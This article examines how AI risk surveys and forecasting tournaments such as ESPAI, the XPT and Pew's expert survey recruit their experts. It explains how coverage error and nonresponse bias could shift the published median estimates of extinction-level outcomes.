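# How AI Risk Surveys and Forecasting Tournaments Recruit Their Experts, and What It Does to the Results

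## Who counts as an AI expert, and how does a sample of them go wrong?

Researchers have polled specialists about the future of artificial intelligence since at least 2009. Some ask how likely AI is to lead to human extinction or to a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Either is called an "extinction-level outcome" here. The researchers usually publish the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size.

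Median estimates of AI risk differ widely between groups. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) put the risk at 0.38 percent. AI researchers who answered the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a project of the research group AI Impacts, put it at 5 percent. People attending a summit on existential security in early 2026 put it at 25 percent, about 66 times the superforecasters' figure. The organisers found the superforecasters through their records in past contests, the AI researchers through the author lists of academic venues, and the summit attendees through the guest list of an event for people who work on such risks.

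Recruitment is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the questions and dates also differed. The XPT question was about extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains. The ESPAI question had no deadline. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that respondents had to assume machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then give a probability to an "extremely bad" long-run result such as human extinction. The summit question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction and did not mention AI. The XPT also closed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

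Superforecasters do not always give low probabilities for AI risks, and a change of question can even put them above the experts. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median answer of 70 percent among superforecasters and 62 percent among experts.

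### Four meanings of "expert"

No public body licenses AI experts or keeps a register of them. When Pew Research Center surveyed experts living in the United States in 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, it had "no readily available list" of them, so its staff compiled one from the authors and speakers at 21 conferences. For its parallel survey of ordinary Americans, Pew could start from a Postal Service file of addresses that covers an estimated 90 to 98 percent of the population. It could also weight the answers, counting some people's replies for more and others' for less until the sample matched the known make-up of the country.

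Pew treats only its survey of the public as representative, even though that survey had a lower response rate than the expert survey. The public rate was 3 percent, counting refusals and dropouts at every stage of building the panel, while about 13 percent of the expert addresses yielded a completed survey. Pew could not weight the experts' answers to match the expert population because nobody knows that population's true make-up. In its *Q&A* on the study, Pew Research Center warns that the expert results represent only the experts who replied.

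There is no register of AI experts, so organisers have to choose a definition. A common one is anyone who has published research in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve by training on data. The ESPAI organisers used it in 2023, when anyone with a 2022 paper at one of six leading venues qualified. The rule is easy to check and leaves little room for favouritism. But it treats a doctoral student who ran the experiments for one paper as equal in expertise to the chief scientist of a laboratory. Publishing also shows skill at building or analysing AI systems, which differs from skill at predicting what those systems will do to the world. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

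Working at a company that builds the most advanced AI systems is another sign of expertise. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind may work with models that outsiders have not seen, and selecting experts by their publications misses staff who publish little. But they also earn their living from the technology, which gives a sceptical reader some reason to discount their reassurances. They are also hard to sample, because outside pollsters have no staff directory.

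People who study AI safety or AI policy for a living have usually thought harder about extinction-level outcomes than most published AI researchers. In ESPAI 2023, which surveyed published researchers, only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. But few people choose to study a danger full-time if they think it is imaginary, so a sample of specialists will include few people who considered the arguments early on and rejected them.

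Many of these specialists have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to do the most good they can using evidence and reasoning. Many effective altruists rank AI risk among the world's most pressing problems, and they have built organisations, grant programmes, conferences and online forums around it. An organiser who recruits through that network will find plenty of specialists, but they will tend to have more in common than their work.

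The last kind of expert is the superforecaster, who qualifies through exceptional accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments rather than through work on AI. Those tournaments mostly asked political and economic questions that resolved fairly soon. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting contests for the US intelligence community in the 2010s. Its forecasters beat the official control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. It is less clear that this advantage carries over to AI and other global risks. The XPT's organisers later reviewed 38 of the tournament's near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion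 Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall.

Some organisers mix these definitions. Pew's list included specialists in ethics and business applications as well as engineers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the standing panel that gave the 62 and 70 percent answers, began with 339 experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes them as "carefully chosen" from industry, academia and elsewhere. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says they include AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers.

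People labelled "AI experts" may not be experts in machine learning. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the XPT, wrote afterwards that he "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten). He dealt with only a small fraction of the participants, so he may have missed those who had it. Still, the XPT's "AI experts" and ESPAI's "AI researchers" could be quite different groups, in which case differences between their median forecasts would partly reflect how each study defined its group.

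### From a population to an answer

A study's definition of expertise determines its target population, the group whose views the study is meant to describe. People drop out at each of several steps between that group and the published median. Mira, a hypothetical researcher who trains language models at a mid-sized company, belongs to the target population if it is all AI researchers. The counts below, from Grace and colleagues, show the steps she would have had to pass to be included in ESPAI 2023.

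| Step | People left | Share of the previous step | Error that can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name collected from publications | about 21,800 | – | Coverage error |
| Email address found | 20,066 | 92% | Coverage error |
| Address works | 18,459 | 92% | Coverage error |
| Survey opened | 3,270 | 18% | Nonresponse bias |
| At least one question answered | 2,778 | 85% | Nonresponse bias |
| Survey finished | 2,650 | 95% | Item nonresponse |

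Mira first has to be in the sampling frame, the list from which the organisers invite people. She is there only because a paper from her doctorate appeared at one of the six venues in 2022. A colleague who does the same work is missing because he last published in 2019. A hospital statistician who helped with a single paper in 2022 is on the list, although she would never call herself an AI researcher. Coverage error occurs when a frame omits part of the target population, like Mira's colleague, or includes outsiders, like the statistician. Organisers can remove some outsiders later. Pew, for instance, opened its survey with two screening questions and turned away 29 people. But screening can't add people who were never invited, such as Mira's colleague.

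The organisers also need a working address. The one on Mira's paper belongs to the university she has since left, so she won't get the invitation unless someone finds her new one. People who have recently changed jobs, including those who have moved from universities to companies, are probably the most likely to be missed this way. The headline response rate leaves them out, because it is the share of people successfully contacted who take part. ESPAI's 15 percent is 2,778 divided by 18,459. Dividing by all 21,800 names on the list would give just under 13 percent.

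Suppose Mira does receive the invitation, which offers $50 for a survey of about 16 minutes on "the future of AI progress". If she ignores it because she has a deadline, the sample gets smaller but its answers change little, since optimists and pessimists are about equally likely to have deadlines. The results become skewed when her reason for ignoring it is related to the answer she would have given. She may find talk of extinction foolish, or she may be so worried about it that she no longer trusts surveys to help. Nonresponse bias is the resulting gap between the respondents' answers and those that everyone in the frame would have given.

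A survey with a low response rate can be badly biased, but neither the low rate nor an imbalance in who replies proves that it is. Grace and colleagues compared samples of responders and non-responders and found that people who worked in industry were only 61 percent as common among the responders as among the non-responders. That imbalance would distort the median only if industry researchers see the risk differently from academics.

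Once Mira has opened the survey, she can still skip a question or close the window halfway through, which is called item nonresponse. It probably distorts results most on questions that people find absurd or upsetting. Item nonresponse was low in ESPAI. On average, 96 percent of those who saw an opinion question answered it, and nobody could continue without answering the question behind the 5 percent median. Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. They count as nonrespondents, but unlike the others, some may have left because of what they saw in the survey.

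Missing answers can also be harmless. To keep the survey short, the organisers gave most questions to random subsets of respondents, so only 1,321 people answered the most widely distributed of the direct questions about extinction. Because the subsets were random, the smaller sample makes the result noisier but doesn't bias it up or down.

A margin of error covers almost none of this. Pew attached one of plus or minus 3.1 percentage points to its 1,013 experts. That matches the textbook formula for a simple random sample of the same size, at 95 percent confidence and for an evenly split question:

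1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,013) ≈ 0.031

The formula measures the uncertainty from drawing a random sample. Pew instead invited everyone whose address it had, and the 3.1 points don't account for any error from people who were missing from the list or ignored the email.

### Surveys and tournaments

ESPAI respondents answer the survey once, alone, and never have to defend their numbers. Taking part requires little effort, so people decide quickly whether to do it, and small things can sway them, such as the fee, a familiar name among the senders, or a hint of the subject. Who takes part also depends heavily on the recruitment channel, the path by which a person enters a study.

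An event devoted to AI risk is an extreme case of such a channel. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, gave the same questionnaire before and after a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and matched the two sets of answers for 89 people. A title like that attracts a particular audience, so even the answers from before the talk are weak evidence of the views of people who stayed away.

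A forecasting tournament demands far more of its participants than a survey does. They make forecasts, explain them, debate them with one another and revise them over weeks or months, usually for prizes. The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 59 questions. Few researchers with full-time jobs can take that on, and those who do are likely to have flexible hours, enjoy quantifying things, or believe the subject is very important. Some will drop out. Organisers who need people willing to stay for months will often look for suitable candidates and choose among them using their own judgement, instead of a rule or a random draw. This produces what is called a purposive sample.

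Prizes for accuracy should give forecasters some reason not to bend their numbers towards their convictions, since they lose out when events prove them wrong. Prizes can't do this for human extinction, because nobody could collect one for correctly predicting it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argued that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The XPT's designers therefore rewarded participants partly for predicting what other participants would answer. Under this rule, who takes part affects the incentives as well as the forecasts.

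Specialists and superforecasters in the XPT discussed the questions for four months, but neither group materially changed the other's views, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Each group's final median therefore depended heavily on who had joined it.

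## Where do the big surveys of AI researchers get their names?

The biggest surveys of AI researchers collect names from the bylines of research papers. Most new machine learning work appears at a few large annual conferences, which publish every accepted paper with its authors' names. Organisers can use those names as a sampling frame without asking anyone to judge who counts as an expert.

Katja Grace, who has led all four ESPAI surveys, defends this method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She prefers it to "less transparent judgments of expertise or organic spread", which roughly means choosing people by hand or letting people pass a link along. With an author list, the organisers use their judgement mainly when they pick the venues.

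### How ESPAI 2023 built its list

ESPAI 2023 was sent to people who published a paper in 2022 at any of six venues. NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018), ICML and ICLR are the most prestigious machine learning conferences. AAAI and IJCAI are general AI conferences, which AI Impacts places in "tier 1.5". JMLR is a leading machine learning journal.

The organisers copied about 21,800 authors' names from the papers. They looked for addresses first in the papers themselves, then in other AI papers and elsewhere, and found 20,066. The 8 percent they couldn't find probably differ from the rest, because someone with many papers and a university web page is easier to find than someone who published once and left the field.

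They then put the addresses in random order. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the first 1,003 people were offered payment in their invitations and the next 1,003 were not. Because the order was random, any difference in response rates had to come from the money or from luck. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers offered $50 to everyone.

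Each person received an announcement, then an invitation with a private link, then several reminders. The private link made it hard for people who weren't on the list to take the survey. Anyone who answered at least one question counted among the 2,778 respondents. The 2,650 who "finished" apparently reached the last question, though they may have skipped others.

This was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues have since surveyed more than 4,000 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026).

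### Earlier author lists

Before 2023, surveys on the future of AI used shorter lists of names, mostly from the same two conferences. The table shows the sampling frames and the median probability that respondents gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, from machines that outperform people at everything.

| Survey | Papers that put an author on the list | Median for "extremely bad" |
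|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | NIPS and ICML, 2015 | 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2018 | 2% |
| ESPAI 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 (a random half of the authors) | 5% |
| ESPAI 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR, 2022 | 5% |

ESPAI 2022 went to only a random half of the authors because its organisers shared the addresses with another survey. Halving the sample this way added noise but no bias. The survey had 738 respondents, 17 percent of those contacted.

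Baobao Zhang and colleagues modelled their 2019 sampling frame on the one used for ESPAI 2016. Their paper *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) covers the questions on trust and governance, and they published the forecasts separately. Grace and colleagues report that 524 of the 2,652 people invited took part, a response rate of 20 percent. Zhang's team also invited some people who had already answered in 2016, and it counts 3,030 people contacted in all, which lowers the rate to 17 percent. The repeat invitations make the sample slightly different from a pure author list, because people who have answered one survey about the future of AI have shown some willingness to answer another.

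The 2 percent median is an outlier. It is less than half the medians from 2016 and 2022, even though all three surveys used the same conferences and the same answer category. Surveys that recruit from similar lists of conference authors can evidently get quite different results, whether because opinions changed, different people replied or something in the questionnaire affected the answers.

The gap may also look bigger than it is, because people tend to give round numbers. If most respondents answer 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent, the median can only jump between those values, and a modest shift in opinion may move it from 2 to 5. In ESPAI 2023, 57.8 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. If 8 in every 100 respondents had moved from that group to a lower answer, the median would have dropped below 5 percent.

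The NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022, by Julian Michael and colleagues, targeted people who publish at computational linguistics conferences. NLP stands for natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. According to Grace and colleagues, 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part. That 5 percent isn't comparable with ESPAI's 15 percent, which counts only people with a working address.

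In the metasurvey, 36 percent of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In ESPAI 2023, 38 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. These percentages are close, but we can't use them to judge whether language researchers and machine learning researchers agree, because the questions were too different. "Plausibly" has no fixed probability, so one respondent might use it for a 1 percent chance while another might not use it even for a 10 percent chance. The metasurvey also set a deadline, and its threshold was a nuclear war rather than extinction.

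### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran ESPAI a fourth time in 2024, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published the results, including the response rate and the medians. AlexChalk (2025) asked readers of an effective altruism forum for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. She also describes them as coming soon in her FAQ, where she mentions that the survey went to tens of thousands of people, so the list was probably at least about as long as the one for 2023.

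Other researchers have therefore kept using the 2023 figures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April, cites no later survey by AI Impacts. In November, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared the answers of 241 AI models with those of 1,321 researchers, the number who answered the most widely distributed extinction question in 2023.

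Those answers are now three years old, and opinion may well have changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In ESPAI 2023, about 35 percent said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. The questions are too different for a precise comparison, but the newer result is a reason not to assume that the 2023 answers reflect current opinion.

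### Who is missing from an author list?

The ESPAI 2023 list is nearly complete as a list of people who published at six venues in 2022. The paper's title, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, fits that population. Coverage error becomes a problem when someone quotes the results as the views of "AI researchers" or "AI experts", because the list leaves out several groups that those terms include.

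The most important people these surveys miss may be staff at AI companies who build advanced systems without publishing. Some evidence suggests that people at these companies see the future differently from academics. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at universities and at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The academics were more sceptical that self-improving AI would lead to explosive growth. But 25 selected people are too few to show how large the difference is.

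*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for one company, Anthropic, where 91 percent of staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. Published AI researchers could fall between these figures or outside them, so the comparison doesn't show how much ESPAI's results would have changed if its list had included more company staff. People who expect fast progress also don't necessarily expect disaster.

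ESPAI's 2023 data point the other way, since the median answer on extinction was 5 percent for respondents in both industry and academia. This suggests that industry researchers who publish hold similar views to academics on this question, though many of them presumably work far from the most advanced systems. It doesn't show how their colleagues who don't publish would have answered.

Ethicists, social scientists, lawyers and specialists in security or public policy are also mostly absent, unless they helped with a technical paper. Their absence matters more for some questions than for others. A machine learning researcher knows something about whether a system can be made reliable, but whether governments would notice a failure and respond in time is closer to a policy specialist's work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*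 presents the views of 350 foreign policy experts, few of whom are likely to have had a paper at NeurIPS. Almost all of them think governments are failing to keep pace with AI.

The list also omits AI researchers who publish only at other venues, such as the major conferences in computer vision, robotics and computational linguistics. ESPAI would not have invited these researchers.

Surveys that find researchers through their papers also miss people who never entered the field. People who doubt that AI will amount to much have less reason to enter it, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists this kind of selection among the limitations of expert surveys. It probably makes forecasts of progress too fast. Its effect on risk estimates is harder to guess, since people who expect AI to become very capable may still expect the consequences to be bad.

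How much could the missing people change the median? Suppose they make up a share *m* of the target population, and suppose the respondents represent everyone else. In ESPAI 2023, 38 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 10 percent. If every missing person would have done the same, the share of the whole population at 10 percent or more would be

0.38 × (1 − *m*) + *m*

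This reaches one half when *m* is about 0.19, and the median then rises from 5 to 10 percent. If instead every missing person would have answered below 5 percent, the share of the population at 5 percent or more would be 0.578 × (1 − *m*). That share falls below one half once *m* passes about 0.135.

So if the list missed a fifth of the people it was supposed to represent, the median could be as high as 10 percent if they all would have given high answers, or below 5 if they all would have given low ones. Real groups are more mixed. If 70 percent of the missing people would have answered 10 percent or more, the missing group would have to make up three eighths of the population to raise the median to 10. Nobody knows the true value of *m*, because it depends on who counts as an AI researcher. But a group as small as the technical staff of a few leading companies could hardly move this median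 on its own, however unusual its views.

### Students, minor co-authors and a growing field

Surveys that recruit from author lists also invite students and minor co-authors, since one paper is enough to qualify. In ESPAI the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for only five years.

Excluding junior researchers would change the results less than one might expect. Grace and colleagues report that 57.8 percent of all respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. The share was 59.0 percent among those with at least 1,000 citations and 56.3 percent among those with at least 10,000, so a stricter citation rule would have left the median at 5 percent.

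Time in the field makes more of a difference. The share was 51.4 percent among people with at least ten years in their current field and 48.0 percent among those with at least twenty. Since the second figure is below half, the median for the most experienced group must be below 5 percent. This could be noise, because the group is probably small and the figure is only two points short of half. But the share falls steadily with experience, which suggests that a list of newcomers would give a slightly higher risk estimate than a list of veterans.

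Newcomers make up a good part of the list because the field is growing. ESPAI's numbers suggest that its list of NeurIPS and ICML authors grew from roughly 8,700 people in 2022 to 10,700 in 2023. If the 738 respondents in 2022 were 17 percent of the people contacted, the survey contacted about 4,300 people, who were a random half of the list. In 2023, 58 percent of those who opened the survey had a paper at one of these two conferences, and the estimate for that year assumes the same was true of all 18,459 working addresses.

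That is an increase of nearly a quarter in one year, so at least 2,000 people on the later list, almost a fifth of its NeurIPS and ICML authors, weren't on the earlier one. The true number must be higher, because some of the earlier authors will have dropped out. Two ESPAI surveys with the same membership rule therefore cover partly different groups of people, and the median can change between them without anyone changing their mind.

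The one-year window adds to this turnover. A researcher who publishes at the chosen venues every third year appears on only a third of the lists, while one who publishes there every year appears on all of them. Prolific authors and members of large teams that put many names on each paper are therefore more likely to be listed.

Growth matters most if it changes the balance between groups with different views, and groups from different regions are a plausible example. In 2023, about 39 percent of the respondents who forecast the arrival of human-level AI (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people) had earned their first degree in Asia. As a group, they expected it 11 years earlier than the others. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for people who had studied in North America or Europe.

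If the share of respondents with Asian degrees rose by ten percentage points and nobody changed their mind, the forecast date would move earlier by roughly 0.10 × 11, or 1.1 years. That would be worth correcting for when comparing surveys a year apart, but it is far too little to explain the change in ESPAI between 2022 and 2023, when the date by which respondents saw a 50 percent chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047.

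### Did the four new venues change the answers?

ESPAI also expanded from two venues to six between those surveys, which might have caused the 13-year shift. Grace and colleagues checked this with the 2023 data. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 1,895 had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 1,375 only at the four new venues.

The 50 percent date for human-level AI differed by three months. The difference was under seven months for 35 of the 38 milestones checked. The exceptions were telephone banking by AI (1.3 years), beating professional testers at all Atari games (4.5 years) and the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people (6.3 years).

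The paper isn't entirely clear about which groups these numbers compare. Its appendix describes a comparison of the two original venues with the four new ones, but the main text describes one of NeurIPS and ICML authors with the full sample. If the main text is right, the published figures understate the gap, because NeurIPS and ICML authors make up 58 percent of the full sample and are on both sides of the comparison. The gap between them and the other 42 percent would be about 2.4 times as large (1/0.42). It would be seven months instead of three for human-level AI, and 15 years instead of six for the full automation of labour.

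This ambiguity hardly matters for the comparison between 2022 and 2023, because the four new venues explain little of the change on either reading. Adding them moved the group's date for human-level AI by about three months at most, out of a shift of 13 years, and its date for the full automation of labour by about six years at most, out of a shift of 48.

The check is much less informative about risk, because it compares only dates. Two groups can agree on when human-level AI will arrive and disagree on whether people will survive it. Grace points out in her FAQ that the answers on existential risk stayed similar when the pool of venues grew. The medians did stay the same, but the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent between 2022 and 2023, and the share of respondents who put it at 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent. Because the year and the venues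 changed together, we can't tell from these figures whether authors from the added venues were less worried or researchers in general had become less worried. Splitting the 2023 risk answers by venue, as Grace and colleagues did for the dates, would help separate the two explanations.

The check also provides little evidence about people who publish at none of the six venues. Researchers at the new venues are similar to those at NeurIPS and ICML, and more than a quarter of them (529 out of 1,904) had published at one of those conferences too. Agreement between such similar groups is weak evidence about the views of a security analyst, or of an engineer who stopped publishing after joining a company. Both groups also consist of people who chose to open the survey. If researchers with a particular view tended to ignore the invitation, and did so equally at every venue, the two groups would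 still have agreed.

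## What can a survey show when about 15 percent reply?

About 85 percent of the researchers whom ESPAI reached in 2023 gave no answers, and nobody knows what they would have said. But we can work out how much their answers would have to differ from the respondents' to change the results. Survey researchers have also studied how well a response rate predicts the error caused by missing answers.

### Two formulas for the bias

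The mean answer of everyone in a sampling frame combines the respondents' mean and the nonrespondents' mean, each weighted by the size of its group. Subtracting that overall mean from the respondents' mean, which is the figure a survey publishes, leaves the nonresponse bias. With *r* for the response rate:

bias = (1 − *r*) × (respondents' mean − nonrespondents' mean)

The bias is the difference between the average answer of the people who replied and that of the people who didn't, multiplied by the share who didn't. ESPAI's respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 9 percent. If the nonrespondents would have averaged 5 percent, the bias would be 0.85 × 4, or 3.4 percentage points, and the true mean for the sampling frame would be 5.6 percent. If they would also have averaged 9 percent, there would be no bias at any response rate.

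A second formula starts from individuals. Suppose each person in the frame has some probability of replying, which is high for a student with a free afternoon and low for the director of a laboratory. The bias to expect is then approximately

bias = (covariance of reply probability and answer) ÷ (average reply probability)

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Here it is positive if people with high risk estimates are more likely to reply, negative if they are less likely to, and zero if replying is unrelated to the estimate. The same survey can therefore be accurate on one question and badly wrong on another, because people's likelihood of replying may be related to their answers to one question but not the other.

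Suppose half the people invited to a survey are worried about AI, and 20 percent of the worried half reply, compared with 10 percent of the other half. The response rate is 15 percent, and two thirds of the respondents are worried, so the survey overstates the share who are worried by about 17 percentage points. If the organisers raised those reply rates to 80 and 40 percent, the response rate would rise to 60 percent, but two thirds of the respondents would still be worried and the bias would be the same.

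Higher response rates do help in one way, because they limit how much more likely one group can be to reply than the other. If 90 percent of this frame replied, at least 80 percent of the less willing half must have replied, so the worried half could be at most 1.25 times as likely to reply as the other half.

Both formulas apply to means and shares, so they can't be used directly on a median. But they can be used on the share of ESPAI respondents who answered 5 percent or more, which was 57.8 percent. The median stays at 5 percent or above as long as that share is more than half.

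### The worst case

What if we assume nothing about the people who didn't reply? If none of them would have answered 5 percent or more, the share in the whole frame would be

0.15 × 0.578 ≈ 0.087

If all the nonrespondents would have given that answer, the share would be 0.087 + 0.85, or 0.937. The true share could be anywhere from 8.7 to 93.7 percent. The median could take any value, because the nonrespondents are a majority and their answers alone could determine it. If they all thought extinction impossible, the median would be zero.

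The width of such a range equals the share of people who didn't reply, so even surveys with good response rates produce wide ranges. *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of nonresponse in the 1980 General Social Survey, gives the example of a survey that three quarters of people answer. If 50 percent of those who reply give a particular answer, the figure for everyone surveyed could be anywhere from 37.5 to 62.5 percent. The analysis calls these ranges "so large as to be meaningless" for all but the smallest nonresponse rates.

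Of the 2,704 people who answered this question for Grace and colleagues, 38 percent, or about 1,030, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. Even if every nonrespondent would have given a lower chance, those answers are enough to refute the claim that only a handful of published AI researchers take the danger seriously. ESPAI can't show that most of them do without some assumption about the nonrespondents.

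### How much selection would change the median?

The worst case assumes that all the nonrespondents hold the same view, which is hard to believe. A more realistic assumption is that people with a certain view were *k* times as likely to reply as everyone else.

The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the share of people who hold a view divided by the share who don't. Among respondents, 57.8 percent answered 5 percent or more, so the odds are 0.578/0.422, or 1.37. If people who hold this view were *k* times as likely to reply as people who don't, the odds in the frame are 1.37/*k*. The share in the frame is those odds divided by one plus those odds.

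The table applies this to the people who answered at least 5 percent and, separately, to those who answered at least 10 percent.

| How likely people with the view were to reply, compared with the rest (*k*) | Share of the frame at 5% or more | Share of the frame at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 73% | 55% |
| Two thirds as likely | 67% | 48% |
| Equally likely | 58% | 38% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 48% | 29% |
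| Twice as likely | 41% | 23% |
| Three times as likely | 31% | 17% |

If *k* is above 1.37, the first share falls below half and the median falls below 5 percent. With an overall response rate of 15 percent, a small difference in response rates would be enough, such as about 17 percent of the more worried group replying and 13 percent of the less worried.

Selection in the opposite direction would have to be somewhat stronger to move the median up to 10 percent. People who answered 10 percent or more would have to be less than about 0.61 times as likely to reply as the rest.

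A median below 5 percent could still be well above zero. Grace and colleagues report that 64 percent of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so at least 64 percent gave extremely bad outcomes a non-zero probability. These respondents outnumbered those who answered zero by at least 1.78 to 1. The median for the whole sampling frame could therefore be zero only if people with non-zero answers were at least 1.78 times as likely to reply as people who would answer zero.

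### Is 15 percent a bad sign in itself?

When Grace (2024) presented the results on an effective altruism forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader posting as "lilly" objected to the response rate. Lilly argued that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered it differently. Lilly considered nonresponse a concern when the response rate is below about 70 percent, and noted that the medical journal *JAMA* asks for more than 60 percent and the *BMJ* for more than 65.

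The response rate is a poor guide to bias, although thresholds like these treat it as one. The best-known evidence is *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008), which collected 59 studies designed to measure the bias. Each study had some way of learning about the people who didn't answer, such as matching the sample to administrative records or going back to people who had not replied at first. According to a 2013 report by the US National Academies, the studies showed very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the measured bias. The report adds that if the two rose and fell together, organisers could reduce bias simply by working harder to get replies.

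The 59 studies yielded 959 estimates of bias, about 16 per survey. Estimates from the same survey share a single response rate, so the rate can't explain why some show more bias than others. Mixing these differences within surveys with the differences between surveys could make the response rate look less important than it is.

Brick and Tourangeau (2017) therefore re-examined the data with one combined bias score for each survey. *Response Rates and Responsive Design* (2017), a blog post on the reanalysis, reports that their results depended somewhat on how they built the score. Brick and Tourangeau still describe the relationship between response rates and bias as relatively weak. *Survey mode and nonresponse bias* (Rybak and Scrivner, 2023) likewise calls the simple response rate "a feeble measure of study quality".

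This research weakens lilly's general argument from the 15 percent response rate, but it doesn't show that ESPAI's sample is unbiased. Lilly also argued more specifically that the survey's topic would put off people with one particular view, and an average over 59 studies on other subjects can't settle that.

ESPAI's response rate is also fairly ordinary. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis by Hamilton of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26 percent. Rates tended to be lower for larger invitation lists, and Hamilton's figures suggest about 10 percent for lists of more than 20,000 people. *Analysis of College Students' Personal Health Information Activities* reports that 9.12 percent of the 28,254 students invited at the University of Kentucky answered an online survey in 2017, with a prize draw as the incentive. Grace and colleagues also mention a 2009 survey of life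 scientists that had a response rate of 15.7 percent.

Lilly replied that 26 percent is much higher than 15, and that few large surveys pay anything close to $50. The first point doesn't account for the length of ESPAI's list, but the second is fair. We can infer from an ordinary response rate that the organisers did about as well as others do, but not whether the people who replied were typical.

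### Could worried researchers be twice as likely to reply?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked lilly to estimate the size of the bias. Roughly 40 percent of respondents had given extinction or something similarly bad at least a 10 percent chance. Christiano calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely as others to reply, the true figure would be about 20 percent. He called a threefold effect "implausibly large" and said that even a twofold one would surprise him.

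His main reason was that the invitation described a survey about progress in AI, so people had little reason to base their decision to reply on their views about extinction. Grace made the same point. Christiano added that opinions have less influence on who replies if people take part for the money. He also noted that the largest gaps between demographic groups, such as academics and industry researchers, were around 1.5 to one. He used that ratio as his starting guess for opinions too, so the 40 percent "might really be 30% or 50%".

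Christiano concluded that the response rate doesn't seriously undermine the survey's main findings. That is reasonable for the finding he chose, because 30 percent of researchers is still a great many. But the 5 percent median is more fragile. His guess of 1.5 is above the 1.37 that would bring the median below 5 percent, so "5 percent or more" is uncertain even for someone who agrees with him.

He also doubted a twofold effect because of what statisticians call the piranha problem. A single behaviour can't have many strong, independent causes, because their effects would interfere with one another. If an opinion only loosely connected to the invitation could double someone's chance of replying, many other traits should be able to do the same, and they can't all do so at once.

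Yet a twofold effect looks less extreme as a correlation. With a 15 percent response rate, *k* = 2 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.14 between replying and giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, with each scored 1 or 0 for everyone in the frame. For *k* = 3, the correlation is about 0.24. Correlations between yes-or-no variables tend to be low, so these numbers somewhat understate the strength of the link, but 0.14 would not be remarkable in social science.

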